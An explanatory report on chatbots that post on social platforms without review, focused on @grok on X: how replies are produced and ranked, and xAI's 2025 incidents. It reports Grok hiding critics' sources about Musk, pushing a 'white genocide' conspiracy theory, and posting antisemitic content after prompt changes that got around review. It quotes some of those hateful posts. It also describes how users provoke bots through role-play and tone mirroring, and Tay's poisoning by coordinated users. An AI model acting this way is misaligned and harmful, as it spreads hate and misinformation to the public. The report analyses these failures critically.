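# Safeguards for unsupervised chatbots on social platforms

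## What is an unsupervised chatbot on a social platform?

An unsupervised chatbot publishes on a social platform without a person approving each post. A user addresses it in public, and software writes an answer that appears under the bot's account name, usually within minutes. The best documented example is @grok, the account through which the chatbot Grok answers people on X (formerly Twitter). Elon Musk owns both X and Grok's developer, xAI, which news reports from 2026 call SpaceXAI. Much of what @grok publishes is ordinary explanation, but in July 2025 it published hateful posts. A statement on the account, quoted by Willison (2025), attributed them partly to an instruction to follow the tone of users' posts.

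In this report, a chatbot is "unsupervised" if no person reviews its posts before they are published. The operator (the company or person that configures and runs the chatbot) may still filter drafts automatically, read complaints and delete posts. The term is unrelated to "unsupervised learning", which is a way of training models.

Chatbots on social platforms go unsupervised largely because they post too much for people to review. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues counted an average of 13,088 replies by @grok an hour between mid-August and mid-November 2025, or roughly 314,000 a day. Staff who spent thirty seconds on each reply would need about 2,600 hours a day to read them all. Even if only one reply in ten thousand were abusive, the account would publish around thirty abusive posts a day.

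Some similar software does not meet the definition. A private assistant can write the same sentences, but only the person who asked sees them. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) points out that most assistants on social platforms, including Meta AI on Instagram, work this way. A scheduled bot that posts earthquake readings publishes without approval, but somebody wrote its template in advance, so its owner knows roughly what it can post. A drafting tool may use the same model as a chatbot, but a person decides whether to publish the text.

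So the definition describes a way of deploying a model. Grok is a private assistant in its mobile app and on its website, and an unsupervised chatbot when someone tags @grok. The rules can also differ between these places. Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media for families, tested all three for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), using accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds. It judged the content rules on @grok weaker than those in the app.

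Platforms run some of these bots themselves, as X does with @grok, and let outside companies run others, such as the account that the search company Perplexity uses to answer tagged questions on X. Companies and users also make characters, such as Meta's AI characters, which are bots with a name, a picture and a written personality. A character falls under the definition only when it posts or comments where others can read. In a private message thread, it is just a private assistant with a persona. Private individuals run agents as well. One example is void, described in its public code repository as *a digital person for bluesky* (Bluesky is a smaller rival of X). An agent like this counts as unsupervised if its owner lets it post without reading the drafts first.

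### The path of one reply

A user who sees a post claiming that a city has banned petrol cars might reply "@grok is this true?" This was the most common message to the bot in its first six months on X, according to Indicator's *Grok is this true*.

The user chooses when to ask, how to word the question and which thread the answer will appear in, but X controls who gets an answer. Mei and colleagues found that about 62% of posts mentioning @grok received an answer. xAI opened the feature to all users in August 2025, with tighter limits for those who did not pay. Wack and Warren (2026) note in *Fact-check?* that X now reserves answers for paying subscribers when demand is high.

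Software next collects the context, which is everything the model reads before it writes: the operator's instructions, the thread, any search results and the request itself. Fetching posts or web pages and adding them to the context is called retrieval. Void's repository documents some rules for collecting context on X. When a post in a thread is missing, the program tries to fetch it directly. It uses no stored copies of threads, which might be out of date, and it leaves out anything posted after the mention it is answering, so that the reply cannot draw on later events. Strangers write most of the material that the operator's rules bring in, and anyone who can post in the thread may be able to add text to the model's context.

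The software adds the system prompt to this material. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. xAI publishes prompts for both its chat assistant and the @grok bot. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reproduces a related template from the same collection, for X's "Explain this post" button. The template has a slot for the post's address, followed by guidelines that call for a set number of short bullet points, a preference for peer-reviewed research, and "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" ("based" is internet slang for unapologetically outspoken). The operator controls this text and can rewrite it without changing the model.

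A large language model then writes the reply. The model is an enormous set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to calculate what fragment of text is likely to come next. The first Grok, from November 2023, had 314 billion weights. Developers set the weights through training. They run the model over a vast body of text and adjust the weights to improve its predictions, then adjust them again using examples and ratings of good and bad answers. The developer controls this whole process and finishes it before anyone uses the model. The weights stay the same between replies from the same model version, but the context differs, and chance plays a part because the software usually draws each fragment from a range of likely ones. Two people who ask about the same claim can therefore get different answers. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed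 about 130,000 posts from the first days of that war and found inaccurate and conflicting verifications.

The operator may choose to run filters before the bot's text is published, or to have none. An output classifier is a separate model that scores a draft, or a post already online, against a content policy, and the operator decides what score blocks or removes the text. Other filters act on the request before the model writes anything. In January 2026, for instance, X blocked some requests for @grok to undress people in photographs, though Common Sense Media's testers still found it fairly easy to obtain such images. The bot's configuration consists of its filters, together with the prompts, the model version, the tools and the routing of requests between them.

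The software then posts the text from the bot's account without a person reviewing it first. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, the median time from request to post was 2.68 minutes.

How far the post travels depends on the ranking system, which selects and orders posts for each user's feed. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the process through the recommender code that X released in 2025. For one user's "For You" feed the system gathers some 1,700 candidate posts and drops those older than 48 hours. A model then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like or a repost. The score has the form

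$$s = m \sum_{i=1}^{15} w_i p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of one kind of engagement, $w_i$ is the weight that X gives to it, and $m$ collects later corrections. For a reply shown to somebody who does not follow its author, the default corrections are 0.75 for being a reply and 0.75 for coming from outside the viewer's network, so $m = 0.5625$. A bot's replies thus start at a handicap with most of the public. How large the handicap is in practice, outsiders cannot tell, because X can override the defaults and every engagement weight in the release is set to zero as a placeholder. The release also contains filters that remove posts which Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. They are off by default. If X has switched them on, a Grok model may be labelling posts that another Grok model wrote.

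On X, companies under one owner control almost everything except the tag and the words in the thread. Control over an agent like void is more divided. Its owner sets the instructions and the retrieval rules, another company may have trained the model, and the platform decides how far the posts spread, so no single party can fix every kind of failure.

### What an audience changes

Researchers long studied chatbots through logs of private conversations between one user and one assistant. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, a collection of public threads involving Grok, argue that such logs miss the incentives of a public setting, where people manage how they look to others. Someone who asks a private assistant whether vaccines work probably wants to know, while someone who asks @grok the same question under an opponent's post may already have an answer in mind and want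 Grok to confirm it in front of others.

Mei and colleagues found many cases of people using Grok in public arguments. One user repeatedly asked it for the names of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19, ten at a time. Others quoted Grok's earlier posts to support their side. When Grok agreed with one participant, the others sometimes began to argue with it. A reply in such a thread has several readers who want opposite things from it, and it may affect someone else more than the person who asked for it.

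Public posts are also hard to take back. The operator can delete a reply, but not the screenshots of it, and Bekavac and Mayer found that X's released ranking code counts a screenshot as a positive engagement. Old replies can even find their way back into the model's context through search. A system prompt for Grok 4 that *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces tries to guard against this: if "inappropriate or vulgar prior interactions produced by Grok" turn up in search results, the model is to reject them. (The prompt deals with apps and subscriptions, so it was probably written for the chat assistant and not for the reply bot.)

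Most chatbot replies reach few people. Mei and colleagues checked replies 48 hours after publication and found a median of 20 views, compared with 39,304 for the posts that started the threads. The mean was 147, probably because a few replies had far more readers than the rest. If the sample is typical, multiplying that mean by the daily number of replies gives about 46 million views a day. The usual reply is therefore close to a private answer, and the risk comes from the total number of views and the few replies that spread.

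### What people ask for

Bobek and colleagues give the most detailed early account of the requests. They searched X minute by minute for replies Grok posted between 7 March 2025, the date they give for its integration into the platform, and 28 May 2025. They matched each reply to the post that prompted it, which left 169,137 pairs. They then used Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to label each prompt with a single intent.

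| Intent | Share of prompts | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | 36.6% | "Who is in this picture?" |
| Verification | 17.8% | "Is this real?" |
| Debate | 12.5% | "Who is right?" |
| Humor | 9.9% | "Based on my posts, roast me" |
| Content understanding | 4.4% | "Explain this post" |
| Harassment | 0.4% | "Define woke for this idiot" |
| Casual chat, image generation and other (remainder) | 18.4% | "Ghibli this photo" |

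More than half of the sampled prompts to Grok sought or checked information. About 80% were replies in an existing thread, and 38% of the exchanges touched on politics. Slightly under half of the prompts were in English, so an operator that tests its bot only in English misses more than half of its use. In the sample, 76.8% of users prompted Grok only once.

The model's labels are decent but not exact. On 500 pairs that two research assistants also coded, its average balanced accuracy for intent was 0.767, where 0.5 would be chance. The harassment figure describes users' language, not Grok's, so it is not a rate of harmful posts. The researchers started from existing replies and dropped pairs in which either post had disappeared, so the sample omits requests that Grok never answered and exchanges deleted out of embarrassment or under X's rules. Hostile prompts may well be overrepresented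 in both groups. The study also ends before the failures of July 2025.

Later data show a similar mix of uses, with more arguing. Mei and colleagues labeled 41,735 interactions from August to November 2025, allowing several labels for each. They classed 51% as information seeking and 21.7% as fact-checking. In 18.9% the user wanted support for an argument, and in 13.5% the user was debating Grok itself. Fact-checking and arguing were more common deep in threads, while requests for advice or creative work tended to come at the start.

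Demand for checking claims is large. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, found 1,671,841 English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025 (a later version of the paper has 1,555,275). The bots meet a need that slower systems do not. X's Community Notes lets volunteers attach corrections to posts, but a note appears only after contributors who usually disagree have rated it helpful. Among the posts that Bobek and colleagues studied, the first such note took a median of 21 hours to appear. Wack and Warren studied 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026, and only 3.3% ever displayed a note. Of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict, Grok judged 51.4% true. Community Notes cannot confirm that a post is true, because X does not display notes that do this.

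It is less clear how accurate the bot's fact-checks are. Renault and colleagues had three professional fact-checkers rate 188 posts. In the version of the study that Wack and Warren cite, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. By this measure the bot looks nearly as good as a professional, but the low agreement among fact-checkers also suggests that the posts were hard to judge, and matching one expert on a disputed question is weak evidence of being right. Grok's answers also often give readers little help in judging for themselves. Of those that Wack and Warren examined, 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict without evidence.

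## How can a change to a chatbot's instructions make it post extremist content?

The system prompt is the easiest part of a bot's configuration to change. Further training takes time and computing power, but an edit to the prompt takes effect with the next reply. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) gives examples from several companies. Within a few months, Anthropic changed the prompt for its chatbot Claude from allowing some sexual and violent creative writing to forbidding graphic examples. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree), the company edited the system prompt to limit the problem quickly. Changes to the instructions for xAI's Grok led to three public failures in 2025.

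### Why a few lines change every reply

The software puts the same system prompt into the context of every reply, so a bad line affects all new replies at once. At the average rate Mei and colleagues measured in autumn 2025, @grok would post about 218 replies a minute with that line in its context.

The New York Times tested how much the system prompt alone can change Grok's answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through xAI's interface for programmers. They repeated the questions with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. Asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics" when given the prompt of 16 May 2025. With the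 prompt of 6 July, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. With the prompt of 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but those on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, so the prompt did not override everything the model had learned.

Extremist content should be harder to obtain than a partisan answer, because developers train their models not to produce it. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), researchers asked six models about Nazism, sometimes posing as a user who thought that the Nazis "get judged way too harshly by history". Grok's answers to this user scored 10 at every turn, on a scale where 10 was the firmest condemnation. The audit came out more than a year after Grok's praise of Hitler and probably covered a different model, but it suggests that such training can work well under ordinary pressure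 from a user.

Even so, trained refusals are only tendencies. No separate rule in the weights blocks praise of Hitler. Training has made the words of a refusal far more likely than the words of praise in the contexts that the developer thought to train on. The system prompt is part of the context, so it shifts these probabilities too. Developers also train models to give it priority. Neumann and colleagues describe a ranking in which system messages have the highest privilege, users' messages come second, and material from web searches comes last. This protects the public as long as the operator's instructions are sound, because a user cannot easily cancel them. If the operator's own instructions encourage offence, the ranking works against the refusals. (Some developers define a further layer of rules that operators may not override, but xAI was both the developer and the operator of @grok.)

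Instructions that are harmless on their own can also combine badly. Suppose one instruction tells a bot to match the tone of the post it answers, and another tells it not to worry about offending people. Alone, the first would make the bot sound like a fan under a post about football, and the second would probably make it answer a neutral question bluntly. When both are in one prompt, a racist thread sets the tone for the bot's reply, and the second instruction removes a reason to depart from it. A reviewer may find nothing to object to, since neither instruction mentions race and the hateful part comes later, from the thread. Copying the style or hostility of other people's posts is called tone mirroring, and xAI blamed it for the worst of the three failures.

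### February: an order to ignore sources

In February 2025, just after xAI released Grok 3, people on X asked the model who spread the most disinformation there and what instructions were behind its answer. Euronews (2025) describes one archived reply in which Grok 3 called Musk "a notable contender" and disclosed an instruction to "ignore all sources" that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation.

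Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change in posts that Nolan (2025) quotes in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. He wrote that an employee had edited the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture", and that Musk had played no part. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) gives a slightly different account, in which the review before a larger update missed the edit. It is unclear whether the employee skipped the review or the reviewers missed the edit.

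xAI removed the instruction after users complained, and Euronews found in its own test that Grok again named Musk. Babuschkin promised no new safeguard. He said that "the system is working as it should", since users could read the prompt and had caught the problem. The Decoder pointed out that the same prompt told Grok never to display it.

A bot's prompt may not always explain its behaviour. The Decoder found that by 13 April, both Grok 2 and Grok 3 had stopped naming Musk and Trump as the main spreaders of misinformation. xAI said the prompt had not changed, according to the outlet's article *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). If that is right, the company had probably changed something else, such as the model itself.

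The February edit hid information and did not produce extremist posts. It probably affected only the chat assistant, because Bobek and colleagues report that the reply bot was not integrated into X until 7 March. But it showed that one employee could change what Grok told the public about the company's owner, and that users would notice before the company did.

### May: "white genocide" under a picture of a dog

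On 14 May, @grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. The Decoder reported that someone who asked about a picture of a dog got a long answer about killings of white farmers. When users objected, the bot apologised and then returned to the subject. Aric Toler, a reporter at The New York Times, first documented the pattern, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it independently. The subject of the question made little difference because the instruction was in the system prompt, which is part of the chatbot's context whatever people ask.

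xAI explained a day later that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The edit directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The company restored the earlier prompt, but did not name the person or disclose the wording. It did admit that a control had failed. xAI already had a code review process for prompt changes, and in this case it "was circumvented", according to the statement that Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes.

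On 15 May, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust and suggested that political motives might have shaped it. According to The Decoder, this may have been a side effect of the same edit. Grok had reportedly been told to distrust "mainstream narratives", an instruction that could affect its answers about South Africa and any other subject on which historians agree. The evidence for this wording is weak because it comes from Grok's own replies, and chatbots often invent such details. By 21 May, Grok was using mainstream academic sources on both subjects again.

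xAI made three promises. It would publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website where developers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review. And it would set up a team, on duty around the clock, to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed.

### July: praise of Hitler

In June, Grok posted that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier. Several studies support that claim, but Musk accused the bot of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That weekend, according to PolitiFact, the company added two instructions to the bot's published prompt. One told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. The other told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect",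 as long as they were well substantiated.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some of the code that feeds the reply bot. Over the following day, the bot posted openly antisemitic content. In one reply, it named a woman in a screenshot as "Cindy Steinberg", accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say", according to CBS News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot on X, posts antisemitic comments, later deleted*. The identification was wrong. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced what appears to be the video in the screenshot to a TikTok post from 2021, four years before the floods. When a user asked about the surname remark, the bot said that people with such names, "often Jewish", kept appearing in extreme left-wing activism, as eWeek reported.

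In another post, the bot wrote that Hitler would "spot the pattern and handle it decisively", according to Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update*. It also began calling itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game Wolfenstein. In a letter to Musk published by the U.S. Senate (2025), sixteen members of Congress later wrote that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

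xAI deleted some of the posts and switched the bot off in the afternoon of 8 July, about 16 hours after the update. At the rate that Mei and colleagues measured that autumn, 16 hours would cover about 209,000 replies. The July figure was probably lower, because xAI did not open the feature to all users until August, and most of those replies will have been harmless. The bad instructions were nevertheless in force for every one of them.

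On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Late on 11 July, xAI posted a longer explanation on Grok's X account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. xAI apologised and blamed "deprecated code", meaning old code that it no longer intended to use. According to xAI, the update had reactivated this code, which then added old instructions to the bot's prompt. xAI said that it had since removed the code and rebuilt the surrounding system, and that it would publish the new prompt.

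### xAI's ablation

To find out which of the old instructions had done the damage, xAI ran what engineers call an ablation. They remove one part of a system, run it again and see whether the fault disappears. Here the parts were lines of text. If $H(S)$ is the share of test replies that are hateful with the set of instructions $S$, then the effect of line $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = H(S) - H(S \setminus \{i\})$$

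that is, the drop in hateful replies when only that line is missing. A large drop marks a culprit.

The company blamed three lines in the bot's instructions. The first described the bot as one that tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third was an instruction to "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", and not to repeat information from the original post.

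xAI's clearest explanation concerns the second line. The instruction to follow tone and context, it said, made the bot put consistency with earlier posts in the thread, including vile ones, ahead of answering responsibly or refusing. The bot therefore reinforced whatever leanings users had already brought to the thread, hate speech included.

The request to "keep it engaging" seems to correspond to another effect that xAI listed. The company said that in certain circumstances the bot ignored its "core values" to make the response engaging, and so produced "unethical or controversial opinions". Whoever wrote the line presumably wanted to prevent dull replies, but in a hostile thread an outrageous answer may be more engaging than a refusal. The first line probably made offence seem like a virtue, though xAI listed no separate effect for it and attributed the results to the three lines together.

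Removing lines one at a time has a known weakness, which is that it can miss harmful lines when any one of them is enough to cause the problem. Suppose a chatbot has two instructions and 20% of its test replies are hateful. If it produces hateful replies only when both lines are present, removing either one brings the rate to zero, so the test correctly identifies both and gives each an effect of 20 percentage points. But if either line alone is enough to cause the full 20%, removing one leaves the rate unchanged, and the test wrongly gives both an effect of zero.

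To rule this out, engineers must also remove instructions in groups. The old set that xAI published had eleven instructions, which makes 55 pairs and 2,048 combinations. xAI wrote of "multiple ablations and experiments", so it may well have tested groups. But it released no rates, test threads or numbers of trials, so nobody outside the company can tell how strong the three effects were.

### Does the explanation hold up?

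Parts of this explanation fit the evidence well. A bot that copies the tone of a thread will do most harm where the thread is already hateful, and Musk's remark about compliance is consistent with this. The New York Times experiment supports the claim that a few lines of instructions can greatly change Grok's answers. The Times also tested a business version of Grok that runs without xAI's editorial instructions, and its political answers were much more neutral. That makes it less likely that the model would have praised Hitler without something pushing it to.

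The timing is harder to reconcile with xAI's account. Over the weekend of 5 and 6 July, a user asked Grok whether "a particular group" ran Hollywood and put subversive themes into films. Fast Company (2025) reported that Grok pointed to "Jewish executives". The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* gives a fuller exchange, which shows that the question was plainly leading. But the old instructions did not return until late on Monday 7 July, so they cannot explain the weekend reply.

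The "politically incorrect" instruction is a possible cause. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) interviewed Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, for *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. Hansen considered the new prompt more aggressive than earlier ones and dated the edit to Monday, but the Times used a version from Sunday 6 July, so the edit may have come before or after the Hollywood reply.

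xAI left this instruction out of its list of culprits, but it deleted it from the published prompt on 9 July, according to the record of edits that Neumann and colleagues reproduce. On 12 July it added a similar one, which said that a response "can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated". The deletion suggests that someone at xAI suspected the line, while its return suggests that the company had cleared it.

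The ablation may not be conclusive. The published line and the old line about offending the politically correct express much the same attitude, and both were probably in the bot's context for 16 hours. When two lines are this similar, removing one at a time can easily understate the effect of each. xAI did not say whether it had tried removing the published line as well. This does not prove that the published line contributed to the extremist posts, since it also requires good evidence, which antisemitic tropes lack.

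Critics also object that the bot raised antisemitic themes unprompted. Engadget reported that some replies contained Nazi references nobody had asked for, and that the bot began to mention "Cindy Steinberg" in other posts, including the one about Hitler. Tone mirroring cannot explain such a reply if the thread contained nothing hateful. The instruction not to be afraid to offend might, since it applied in every thread. The hateful material may also have come from somewhere less visible than the user's question, such as an earlier post or a search result. The deletions make this hard to determine, because a screenshot of a reply rarely shows everything the model read.

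xAI blamed the instructions, not the underlying model, but on 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (post reproduced in Maginative, 2025). The foundation model is the model before the operator adds any instructions. Both explanations could be true if the model had learned antisemitic material from its training text and the old instructions made it more likely to repeat that material. In that case, deleting the old instructions would have made such posts less likely without removing what the model had learned.

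Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, asked whether users had provoked the rants or whether the instructions had been flawed all along. He said in The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'* (2025) that the public has "zero visibility" into how developers build such models. Outsiders cannot inspect the old code, find out who approved the update or rerun the bot as it stood on 8 July. xAI has also not documented Grok's training data and alignment methods in any detail, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The old instructions probably made the failure much worse, but they were probably not the only cause of Grok's antisemitic replies that week.

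### Three routes to failure

The incidents followed different routes, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

Someone can edit the prompt without review. This happened in May by xAI's own admission, and in February if Babuschkin's first account is right. The person needs only access to the prompt and a reason to change it, which may be political or mistaken. Babuschkin said that the employee in February had thought the change would help. Such edits can be crude because no colleague has read them, and crude edits are easy for the public to spot, as when a bot answers a question about baseball with a lecture on South Africa.

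A code change can bring old instructions back. On xAI's account, this was the main route in July. Nobody needed to write a new sentence or even open the prompt. An engineer who reviews such an update sees a change to the program, and the instructions that it will attach to the prompt may sit in a file that the update does not touch. A company can therefore review every edit to its prompt and still put a prompt into operation that nobody has reviewed. (Neumann and colleagues attribute the July failure to "unauthorized changes", but that was xAI's explanation for May.)

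The remaining route is an edit that the company approves without foreseeing its effects. The "politically incorrect" instruction is the likely example, as it matched Musk's public wishes and appeared in the official prompt. Fixes can also have unforeseen effects. On 15 July, xAI changed the prompt again, partly because its new model, Grok 4, had searched the web for its own "surname" and found the MechaHitler meme, as Willison reported. The lines xAI deleted that day included one telling the bot to "never parrot the crap from context", which looks like an earlier attempt to stop tone mirroring. Neumann and colleagues found that developers rarely report systematic tests of what their system prompts do. Approved edits may be the hardest to catch, because everyone involved wanted the change and will tend to see its first effects as success.

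### Were the promises of May in force in July?

xAI had kept the first promise in part. It did publish prompts on GitHub, and this let outsiders find the "politically incorrect" line within days. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article about the edit appeared on the morning of 8 July, while the bot was still online. But the published text was not everything that the bot received. Willison looked for the line about telling it like it is and reported that it was absent from the history of the published prompts. He noted that xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and judged this process inadequate.

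It is unknown whether the mandatory review was working. xAI said in its July statement that it tests changes to @grok before release, first on the model and then on the whole bot, but it did not say whether the update of 7 July had gone through these tests. Either the tests missed a serious fault or the review rule had a gap that let the update skip them. The members of Congress asked xAI which checks it had introduced since May and requested an answer by 11 August 2025. The promise of mandatory review concerned employees who modify the prompt, so xAI could have kept it and still let the old instructions through.

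The evidence on the monitoring team is no better. xAI said that it "observed undesired responses" on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate at once. Since the update went live at 11 p.m. the night before, the company may have taken anywhere from an hour or two to half a day to notice the problem. Even if staff first saw the posts at noon, the bot stayed online for about three more hours. The press had also reported the reply about Jewish executives on Sunday 6 July, so a team watching for such answers had a warning before the old instructions came back. On 8 July the Grok account announced that xAI had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" (quoted in Combat Antisemitism Movement, 2025). Either the bot had no such filter until then, or the filter had let the posts through.

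## How do users and surrounding posts draw a chatbot into hateful content?

Hostile text from the public can get into a chatbot's posts in three ways. Some bots learn from their users after release, so what users teach them lasts beyond the conversation. Most bots also imitate, to some extent, the thread they are replying to, but this stops when they move to another thread. Finally, bots that search the web can retrieve hostile posts from elsewhere, and may do so again in new conversations for as long as those posts stay online. xAI blamed imitation for the antisemitic posts of July 2025, while the best-known case of harmful learning dates from 2016.

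### Learning from users after release

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Tay had the persona of a young American woman, and its website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reported. Within hours, the bot was repeating users' racially charged remarks and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. It also denied the Holocaust. Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours, as BBC's *Tay* reported.

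Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised on 25 March and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. He wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a critical oversight. A spokesperson told eWeek that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills". Neither statement explained the vulnerability, so it is unclear how much Tay learned. The offensive posts that Tay composed itself are better evidence that users' messages had changed it than the remarks it repeated, because a bot can repeat a remark without learning anything.

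A bot that learns from users' messages stores them as examples or uses them to adjust its weights. Either method gives organised groups too much influence. Suppose 10,000 ordinary users send five messages each on many subjects, while 200 trolls send 100 each on one theme. The trolls are 2% of the users but supply 29% of the messages, and their messages are the most consistent.

Users cannot teach a bot in this way if its weights are fixed at release, as @grok's are, but they may still influence the next version. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen et al., 2025) notes that companies typically keep training their chatbots on conversation logs and human feedback. xAI discloses little about this, and Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* scores it zero for information on the user data it trains on.

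In June 2025, Musk publicly asked X users to post "things that are politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" for use in training Grok. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the replies included claims that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of deaths and that exposure to second-hand smoke was not real. A developer that retrains later has time to remove such material first, which Microsoft did not have with Tay. Anything the developer misses may stay in the model until the next round of training.

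Some operators also give a bot a memory, a store of notes that the software adds to later contexts. A note taken from a hostile user would persist too, but the operator could delete it without retraining the model.

### Imitating the thread

A model's output depends on everything in its context, even when its weights are fixed. People replying to a string of insults often add more, and a model trained to predict text learns this pattern. Safety training works against this tendency, which the operator's instructions can strengthen or weaken.

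Models can pick up hostility without being told to match anyone's tone. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) had several models stand in for real social media users. Only a small share of each model's replies were toxic when the prompt contained none of the user's tweets, but toxicity rose when the researchers added a sample of them. The larger models often wrote replies that were more toxic than the sample tweets, so a more capable model may be a better mimic without being any safer. These agents had a particular person's writing to copy, so the experiment doesn't show how often a reply bot would pick up a stranger's tone.

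Yan and colleagues looked for mirroring in ordinary use by collecting 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had chosen to share publicly. For each conversation, they averaged the toxicity of the user's messages and of the chatbot's, then checked whether more toxic users also got more toxic answers. The Spearman rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings, was between 0.45 and 0.66 for all five chatbots, so the pattern is not limited to Grok.

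The correlation does not show that the users' tone made the answers toxic. If a person pastes in an abusive letter and asks for a translation, both the request and the translation score as toxic, although neither the person nor the chatbot is being hostile.

A bot can also imitate its own hostile replies. When it next answers in the same thread, its context may include its earlier reply and the responses of people it angered. The effect is limited to that thread, but it can continue after the first user leaves, because anyone who tags the bot there later may give it the same posts to imitate.

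### What @GrokSet found

Migliarini and colleagues measured how often Grok's public replies were toxic. To build their dataset, @GrokSet, they searched for replies by @grok and traced each thread back towards its first post. The dataset has 1,098,394 posts in 182,707 threads, from March to early October 2025. They ran the bot's replies through Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity, and three annotators read every reply it flagged.

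Detoxify flagged 366 replies, or 0.09% of the total, which implies a collection of about 400,000 bot replies. Each flagged reply has one label.

| Label | Replies flagged |
|---|---|
| Obscene | 150 |
| General toxicity | 117 |
| Insult | 63 |
| Sexually explicit | 36 |
| Severe toxicity | 0 |
| Threat | 0 |
| Identity attack (abuse aimed at a group, such as a religion or race) | 0 |

The annotators found that Grok was rarely toxic unprompted and identified two common patterns. In one, a user asked Grok to answer as a character or in somebody's style, and it prioritized staying in character over its usual restraint. In the other, tone mirroring, a user swore at Grok or wrote in aggressive slang, and Grok answered in kind, sometimes while giving an accurate explanation.

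Neither pattern takes technical skill. Migliarini and colleagues describe the bot's safety training as "shallow" because the bot treated a style as an instruction and failed to recognise that the style itself could be abusive. They found no case in which the bot complied with a directly dangerous request, such as one for help building a bomb.

Much of the provocation they examined also failed. Grok rarely confronted trolls or refused to answer them. It usually gave a mild reply and changed the subject. When one user worked an antisemitic conspiracy theory into a question about a Japanese cartoon, Grok answered the part about the cartoon and said the conspiracy theory did not belong there.

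The study also found an engagement gap between people and the bot. Leaving out the post that started each thread, human posts averaged 54.5 likes and 4.48 replies, compared with 38.8 likes and 2.55 replies for Grok's. Since a few popular threads can distort such averages, the researchers also compared posts within the same thread, using the model

$$\log(y+1) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 G + u + \varepsilon$$

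where $y$ is the number of likes or replies, $G$ is 1 for a post by Grok and 0 for a post by a person, $u$ is the popularity of the thread and $\varepsilon$ is chance variation. For replies, $\beta_1$ was $-0.470$. Since $e^{-0.470} - 1 \approx -0.375$, Grok's posts received about 37.5% fewer replies than human posts in the same thread. They received about 8.3% fewer likes. Only quote posts went slightly the other way, with an average of 0.68 for the bot and 0.55 for people.

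Migliarini and colleagues suspect that Grok's neutral tone is one reason its replies don't get more attention, since strong emotion and group loyalty tend to help posts spread. They did not test this. If they are right, the restraint that keeps most of Grok's replies harmless also limits their reach.

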